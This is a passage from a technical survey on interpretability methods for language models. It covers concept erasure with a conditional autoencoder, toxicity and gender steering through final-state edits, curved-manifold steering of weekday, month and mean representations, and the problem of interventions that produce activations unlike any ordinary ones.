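The paper's main theorem says how much information the code keeps in the ideal case. Entropy, H(X), is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and H(X|C) is the number still needed once C is known. Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of C, then

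$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C)$$

Z is a function of X, so C adds no information about Z once X is known, and I(X;Z) equals I(X,C;Z). This is the sum of I(C;Z), which is zero because C and Z are independent, and I(X;Z|C). The second term equals H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C), and H(X|Z,C) is zero because reconstruction is perfect.

No other function of X that is independent of C can keep more information about X, because H(X|Z,C) is never negative. The paper calls this perfect nonlinear guardedness, meaning that the code contains no information about the concept and keeps as much other information about X as possible.

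The paper also assumes that a concept C and some remaining content U together determine X, that both can be recovered from X, and that U and C are independent. Under these assumptions, H(X|C) equals H(U), so the code keeps exactly the remaining content. The first equation doesn't need independence, but independence allows a single code to satisfy both conditions.

Obliviator preserves information by maximising HSIC between the code and the original representation, but the paper argues that HSIC is the wrong measure of preserved information. Shrinking every code vector towards zero drives HSIC towards zero, yet no information is lost, because scaling the vectors back up recovers them. Obliviator normalises its vectors, which rules out this example but doesn't in general make HSIC equivalent to mutual information.

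### One code for erasure and counterfactual edits

For the four points, write the concept as c = x₁x₂, with 1 for A and −1 for B. The encoder can output z = x₂. Each class contains one point with x₂ = 1 and one with x₂ = −1, so z is independent of c. The decoder can rebuild the point exactly, because

$$x = (cz,\ z)$$

The points carry two bits of information. One of them is the concept and the code keeps the other, as the theorem requires.

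To make a counterfactual edit, we give the decoder a different concept value. The point (1, 1) has c = 1 and z = 1. Changing c to −1 gives (−1, 1), which has concept B and the same x₂. This is the swap of x₁x₂ that worked earlier, when the experimenter had to choose the coordinates by hand. Here an encoder could learn them from points and labels, and its training would not require the network's output or any knowledge of what the network computes.

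The result of the edit is not unique, however. The code z = x₁ also satisfies both conditions, and with it the edit changes (1, 1) to (1, −1). The choice of code matters if a later layer uses x₁ for something else, but the loss is the same for both codes.

To guarantee a unique edit, the paper also assumes that no rearrangement of the values of U leaves their probabilities unchanged. The four points violate this assumption because the two values of the remaining bit are equally likely and can be swapped. The assumption is hard to satisfy with continuous data, although the paper calls it mild. If U is normally distributed with mean zero, for instance, reversing its sign leaves the distribution unchanged.

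In practice, training may still find the intended edit. The paper simulates a case where U has a three-dimensional normal distribution, so the correct counterfactual is known. The mean squared error was 0.011 for the edited vectors, compared with 1.53 for the unedited vectors. Smooth neural networks probably favour codes that treat the classes similarly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Results on language model representations

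The main experiments used frozen representations from four language models, erasing gender from representations of biographies and dialect from representations of tweets. The table compares methods on BERT's representations of the biographies, with results in per cent. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54 per cent of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Source of figures |
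|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, unsupervised | about 56 | about 56 | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
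| Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |

The autoencoder keeps the most information about profession, although it never sees profession labels. IGBP kept more in its own tests (78.8 per cent), but a classifier could still identify gender about 70 per cent of the time. The rows from different papers are not strictly comparable, because Saillenfest and Lemberger measured leakage with a standard small network, while the autoencoder's leakage figure is the best of three attempts with a network of five hidden layers.

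The autoencoder also outperformed Obliviator on the other models. On GPT-2, it kept about 70 per cent profession accuracy when gender accuracy was around 58 per cent, compared with 56 to 65 per cent for the two versions of Obliviator. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, it kept 76 per cent, compared with 50 to 70 per cent. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it kept about 81 per cent, compared with 66 to 74 per cent, although gender accuracy was still 63 per cent. On one of the two tweet tasks, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, the autoencoder only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels.

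These comparisons come from the autoencoder's developers, who reported the best of five training runs for each method. The gap on BERT is probably too large for this selection alone to explain.

### When the rest depends on the concept

The assumption that U and C are independent fails whenever the concept correlates with other content. In the uneven version of the four points, (1, 1) has probability 0.4, (−1, −1) has 0.1 and the two B points have 0.25 each. The points within A therefore have shares of 80 and 20 per cent, while those within B are equally common. An encoder that adds no random noise can give both classes the same distribution of codes only by giving every point the same code, so exact independence would remove all the information. Keeping z = x₂ would preserve the other bit, but a probe could then guess the concept correctly 65 per cent of the time instead of 50.

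Continuous data behave differently. Suppose a representation records a person's height and sex. The encoder can store the height as a percentile among people of the same sex, which is independent of sex, and the decoder can recover the height from the percentile and the sex. Both conditions of the theorem hold, but a classifier given only the code can no longer determine the person's height. Changing the sex while keeping the code fixed also changes the height to the one at the same percentile for the other sex, which may not be the counterfactual an experimenter wants.

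The paper's simulation varied the correlation between the concept and one of the three coordinates of U. Leakage stayed at chance throughout. The two uncorrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code, but the correlated one became steadily harder to recover as the correlation increased. The error of the counterfactual edits rose from 0.011 to 0.206, yet a probe classified all of them as having the new concept value at every level of correlation. A probe's classification is therefore little evidence that an edit left the other content unchanged.

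### Independence in trained models

The theorem describes a code that satisfies both conditions exactly for the whole population. Training minimises a loss estimated from a finite sample, and because that loss is non-convex, training is not guaranteed to reach the ideal solution. The paper states this limitation, and Akbari and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of optimal erasure. Researchers therefore still have to check trained models with new probes on held-out data.

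One of Akbari and colleagues' own experiments shows how this check can fail. They trained a deeper encoder on Obliviator's loss in a single step. Neural network probes then performed at chance, which would normally count as success, but a support vector machine identified gender correctly about 80 per cent of the time. After they reduced the dimension of the codes with step 2 of their procedure, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. This showed that the original codes still contained the information and the networks had failed to learn it.

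The autoencoder's developers also tried other probes. On the balanced mention dataset, where guessing is right 50.1 per cent of the time, a neural network with four hidden layers identified dialect with 52.9 per cent accuracy, but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3 per cent.

They also tested independence without a probe, using a permutation test that shuffles the concept labels many times and checks whether HSIC with the real labels is larger than nearly all the shuffled values. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of the mention data at the 5 per cent level, so about one rejection would be expected by chance. They rejected independence in none of the samples with 1,000 tweets each, in 4 with 2,000 and in 13 with 5,000. The code is therefore not independent of dialect, but the dependence is small and takes thousands of examples to detect.

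### Edited vectors in a running model

Saillenfest and Lemberger (LEOPARD) and Akbari and colleagues (Obliviator) tested their erased vectors mainly by training new classifiers on them. Neither team ran the vectors through the rest of a network. Obliviator's output would be hard to feed back into the original model. In one run on fine-tuned BERT, only three numbers per biography remained when accuracy at predicting gender had fallen to about 60 per cent. LEOPARD's projection stays in the original space, so one could apply it at a middle layer and run the rest of the network on the result.

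The autoencoder's developers did put edited vectors back into language models, but only at the very end. In Qwen2.5-7B, they edited the final state h, from which the model's last step computes the probability of each word. Replacing h with the decoder's output made the text unusable, because small reconstruction errors accumulated from word to word. They therefore added only the difference between two decoded vectors:

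$$h' = h + \beta\left[d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\right]$$

Here c is "toxic", c′ is "non-toxic" and β sets the strength of the edit. With β = 1, the average toxicity of the model's continuations fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Perplexity, which is higher when the unedited model assigns the text lower probability, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Adding the same vector to every state gave nearly the same toxicity, 0.076, with a perplexity of 4.03.

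The developers also tested the non-linear edit on gender, where it had no clear advantage. In Llama-2-7B, replacing the final state made the model prefer words of the target gender in 99.2 per cent of cases, compared with 92.6 per cent for a fixed vector. The gentler difference formula, which they needed for fluent text, succeeded in 89.5 per cent of cases with β = 1 and 94.8 per cent with β = 1.5, and perplexity was slightly higher than with the fixed vector at both strengths. In BERT, tested with an existing gender probe, shifting each vector by the difference between the class means succeeded 99.97 per cent of the time, compared with 99.92 per cent for the autoencoder.

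These edits are still better evidence about the model than a high IIA from a flexible alignment map, because the autoencoder was trained without the model's predictions and so couldn't have learned which states produce the desired words. However, the edits may have changed more than the concept. In the toxicity data, a prompt's topic alone predicts its label 71 per cent of the time, and the edited continuations strayed further from the prompt's topic.

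The developers chose the final state because later attention layers partly undo an edit at an earlier layer by reading from words whose representations have not changed. But after the final state, the model only computes weighted sums and converts them into probabilities, so it could not use a variable such as x₁x₂ as a middle layer could. Testing for a non-linear mediator with this method would require editing an earlier layer at every relevant word and comparing the result with the best linear edit there.

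## Editing along curved sets of activations (2025 to 2026)

Researchers often steer a language model's output by adding the same vector to every activation. If the activations for a concept lie on a curve, this can push them off it. In 2026, several groups fitted such curves, called activation manifolds, and moved activations along them instead. The outputs then changed more smoothly than with straight-line edits. It is less clear that the curve itself is a mediator, because swapping the linear subspace that contains it can often produce the same final result.

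### From Monday to Thursday

On the earlier circle of weekdays, which has radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1,\ 0) + (-0.90,\ 0.43)\right] = (0.05,\ 0.22)$$

Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart on the circle, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only cos 77.1°, or about 22 per cent of the radius, from the centre. No day lies there, and the distances from this point to the seven days range only from 0.81 to 1.22 times the radius. The arc from Monday to Thursday stays on the circle and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

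A fixed vector also causes a problem when the starting day changes. The step from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding it to Tuesday should give Friday, but it gives (−1.28, 1.22). That point is 1.76 radii from the centre and closer to Thursday than to Friday.

The model's output at the midpoint depends on its later layers. Suppose these layers compute each day's score as the dot product of the activation and that day's position. Each day's score at the midpoint is then the average of its scores at the two ends, which gives 0.20 for Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. The model would still favour Tuesday and Wednesday, though less decisively than on the circle.

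The result changes if the curve bends through more dimensions. Suppose the activations also contain a second circle, in two further dimensions, and the days go around it twice as fast. At the midpoint, Monday and Thursday now score 0.86, while Tuesday and Wednesday score −0.36. A model that scored the days this way would jump from Monday to Thursday without passing through the days between.

Adding a vector to an activation also changes the activation's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) studies seven language models and four sets of concepts. Its probes did about as well on activations rescaled to equal length as on the originals, and probes given only the length did little better than chance. The paper therefore treats changes in direction and length as separate parts of an edit.

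### Fitting a curve and moving along it

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved edits on Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar tasks for months, letters and ages. Each edit changed the activation at the last word of the prompt, at layer 28 of 32.

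To fit the activation manifold, they reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points for the days of the week, and drew a smooth curve called a cubic spline through these averages. The curve is a closed loop for days and months, and is open for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other words together. They averaged these lists by answer and took the square root of every entry before fitting the spline. The ordinary distance between two such lists is then, up to a constant, the Hellinger distance between the original distributions:

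$$d_H(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left\|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\right\|$$

The weekday outputs also form a loop, because the days next to the model's answer get most of the remaining probability. In all four tasks, distances along the activation curve correlated more strongly with distances along the behaviour curve than straight-line distances did.

For each edit, they chose a start value and an end value, such as Monday and Thursday, and placed 50 points on each of two paths:

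$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the two values, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the first path crosses the loop and the second follows it. At each point, the researchers put the activation into the model and averaged the output over 16 questions.

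Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line, which the paper calls teleportation. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day. The flat circle with dot-product scores would not produce such jumps, so the real curve probably bends through more than two dimensions.

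To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues added up their distances from the behaviour manifold over the 50 points:

$$E = \sum_{t}\ \min_{q}\left(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\right)$$

where q ranges over the points of that manifold. For example, suppose an edit gives Monday and Thursday 50 per cent each, and the nearest natural output gives Monday 90 per cent and Tuesday and Sunday 5 each. The inner sum is √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67, and the distance is 0.40.

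| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Total distance from natural outputs, curved edit | Total distance, straight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The total was on average 2.8 times lower for curved edits. For weekdays, though, even the straight edit's total is less than three points as unnatural as the one in the example would add up to, so most of the 50 outputs must have been close to natural. This fits a sudden jump between two ordinary answers better than a long run of unnatural outputs.

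The comparison is flawed because the curved edit replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the activation, while the straight edit replaced the whole activation. This probably matters little for weekdays and letters, which have only 49 and 48 questions. The differences among 49 vectors span at most 48 dimensions, so 64 components can capture all of them. The mismatch could explain some of the curved edit's advantage in the ages task, which has 909 questions. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because curved edits had a similar advantage in all four tasks.

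Wurgaft and colleagues describe choosing a path as choosing how to measure length. Suppose each unit of distance counts as 1 on the weekday circle and 3 anywhere else. The arc from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 units long and has a weighted length of 2.69, while the straight line is 1.95 units long and has a weighted length of 5.85, so the arc is shorter under this measure. Straight-line steering corresponds to weighting distance equally everywhere, and curved steering to weighting it more where the network's activations are rare.

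### Starting from the outputs

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing 20 target outputs along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would produce them. The search began on the straight line between the two average activations and could move within 32 dimensions. If the activation manifold matters to the model's behaviour, the search should move the activations from the line towards the manifold.

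The path found largely followed the manifold. The researchers measured how closely it did so with R², which is 1 if the path lies exactly on the manifold. For weekdays, R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

Two choices weaken this result. The researchers computed R² only in the directions the curved path spans, so the path found could stray in other directions without lowering the score. In every task except weekdays, they also penalised activations of unusual length, to keep the search from taking a shortcut through very long vectors. The need for this penalty suggests that activations far from the curve can also produce natural outputs.

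In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to find good paths without labelled averages or a prescribed order of days. They trained an encoder so that distances between its codes matched the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs, and derived paths from these codes. On the same four tasks, their paths were more natural than both the straight line and the spline for weekdays and months, but less natural than the better of the two for letters and ages. The encoder was trained on output distances, so its success on a measure of outputs is not very surprising. Still, the results show that the spline through the averages isn't the best path for weekdays or months, even when judged by naturalness.

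Oozeer and colleagues say they claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold exists in the model, not that a true one does. This caution seems right for weekdays. No question has an answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the spline's path between the averages for those days is a guess.

### A grid of words and a car on a hill

Some concepts need a surface rather than a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a list of 2,048 words produced by stepping at random between neighbouring squares. The model can learn from such a list which words are neighbours. Its activations formed a bent sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row while leaving the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other changed the column. Edits along a straight line again jumped between distant squares.

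They also trained a small recurrent network to predict video frames of a simulated car in a valley. The activations for the car's position form a loop, because they are similar when the car is at the wall at one end and at the goal at the other. The correlation with distance in behaviour was 0.99 for distance along this loop and 0.06 for straight-line distance.

The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers computed the "behaviour" for this task from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position, so the two curves were bound to be similar. The decoded video frames are better evidence. The car climbed smoothly as the activation moved along the loop, but when the activation moved along the straight line, the car blurred and then appeared at the far end.

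### An inferred mean and its spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how a model represents an average, which, unlike a weekday, can take intermediate values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution the list came from. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100 and the mean varied between 300 and 700, the model's activations lay on a curve.

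The researchers then edited last-layer activations to move the mean from 300 to 500. The straight edit added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide. An edit along a spline through the average activations moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Nothing about changing a mean requires a curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of the number n is

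$$\log p(n) = \frac{n\mu}{\sigma^2} - \frac{n^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every n. Averaging these values for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives exactly the values for a mean of 500, with no change in spread. A model that produced perfect bell curves from weighted sums of its last-layer activations would pass the straight-line test. Llama's failure must come from how it departs from this ideal, perhaps in the probabilities of numbers far from the mean or in the rescaling that it applies before computing the output.

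The wide distributions may be natural for the model. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched from numbers with a mean of 300 to numbers with a mean of 700 partway through the list. The predicted mean moved quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. So the model produces wide distributions when the evidence changes. The straight edit leaves the curve on which the spread is 100, but it may land on a larger surface that includes other spreads. If so, the problem with the edit is poor selectivity, since it changes the spread as well as the mean.

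The researchers also tried edits based on probes for particular means. Moving activations along the difference between the probes for means of 700 and 300 distorted the distribution too. Following a smooth curve through all the probes kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### When an edited activation is unlike any ordinary one

Interchange interventions can also produce activations outside the normal range, even though they copy values from real runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, where every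 combination of values already occurs. They also measure this divergence in practice for three common methods, including a variant of distributed alignment search.

Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless to claims about the output if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if it switches on a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers "A" when the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the class averages to one of the B inputs changes the answer to "A", as an experimenter would predict, but only by activating the third unit, which ordinary inputs never activate. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't have.

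They suggest moving the edited vector to the nearest weighted average of ordinary A vectors. In the example, the answer then no longer changes to "A", which they take to confirm that the original effect was spurious. But the nearest weighted average is the midpoint of the two ordinary A vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and this midpoint also activates none of the three units. The network therefore would not answer "A" for this vector, however the experimenter had arrived at it. Weighted averages of ordinary activations can also lie outside the normal range, as the midpoint between Monday and Thursday does.

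A second remedy adds a term to the alignment map's training objective that pulls each edited vector towards the average of ordinary vectors with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought edited activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small synthetic task, training on a version of this term alone cut the difference between the distributions of edited and ordinary vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The resulting maps also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that bringing edited vectors closer to ordinary ones reduces the risk of activating unused parts of the network but doesn't remove it.

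### The curve or the subspace

Wurgaft and colleagues propose that positions along activation manifolds are the right units for causal analysis. They add that fitting the manifold to ordinary activations helps rule out the degenerate solutions that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps. The spline is much less prone to such solutions than a RevNet because the researchers fit it before making any edits, so it cannot learn which activations produce the desired answers.

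But their edits do not isolate a mediator. For the weekday task, the 64 components can hold everything that differs between the questions, so replacing them effectively replaces the model's whole state at that word. The edit is therefore almost guaranteed to succeed at the end of the path, and a straight path would work equally well there because it ends at the same average activation. The curve affects only the points in between, which an interchange intervention from Monday to Thursday does not use. The researchers also edited only the answer, in a late layer, and left intermediate variables, such as the starting day, to future work.

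Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give a clearer example of what a curve and a subspace each contribute. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters in the current line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count very well (R² of 0.985), even though the model does not store it along a single direction.

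To change the count, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace, at two words and three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The subspace is therefore a linear mediator by the usual definition, and they call it "perfect for causal intervention". They use the curve to explain how the model computes with the count.

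The curve's shape lets the model compare two numbers. If the numbers are angles a and b on a circle, the dot product of their positions is cos(a − b), which is largest when the numbers are equal, whereas on a straight line the product is ab, which grows with both. Some of Claude's attention heads rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match best when the count is slightly below the width. A strong match therefore signals that the end of the line is near. A single direction would not allow this comparison, so the model benefits from the curve even though an experimenter can edit the count without following it.

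Not every graded concept needs a curved edit. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) edited verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. Moving vectors along a low-dimensional linear direction systematically shifted the model's preferences. By contrast, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) makes edits through an invertible non-linear feature map and tests them on a feature that governs refusal.

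Position on a curve can be a non-linear mediator only if the subspace containing the curve also holds something else the model uses, as in the earlier example of a weekday circle whose radius encodes certainty. Wurgaft and colleagues found a possible case in Llama 3.1 70B. When they grouped weekday questions by how many days the model had to add, the average activations formed circles stacked roughly into a cylinder, and the model was less certain of its answer on the circles for larger numbers. If the circles differ only in their position along the cylinder's axis, an experimenter can swap the activation's component in the plane of the circle without changing the uncertainty. If they also differ in radius, the same swap would copy some of the uncertainty. The researchers moved activations around three of the circles and got the days in the right order, but they did not compare this with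 swapping the component in the plane.

The inferred mean is another candidate. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any mean and standard deviation by adding a separate change for each to a common starting point. The predictions did not match the real activations, so the two variables do not simply occupy separate subspaces. This result does not show whether the model uses the part of the activation that depends on both variables together. An interchange intervention could test this by copying the mean from a run with mean 500 and standard deviation 100 into a run with mean 300 and standard deviation 50. A successful swap would make the model predict numbers around 500 with a standard deviation of 50. If every linear swap also changed the standard deviation, but an edit along the curved surface did not, the mean would be a non-linear mediator in a pretrained language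 model.
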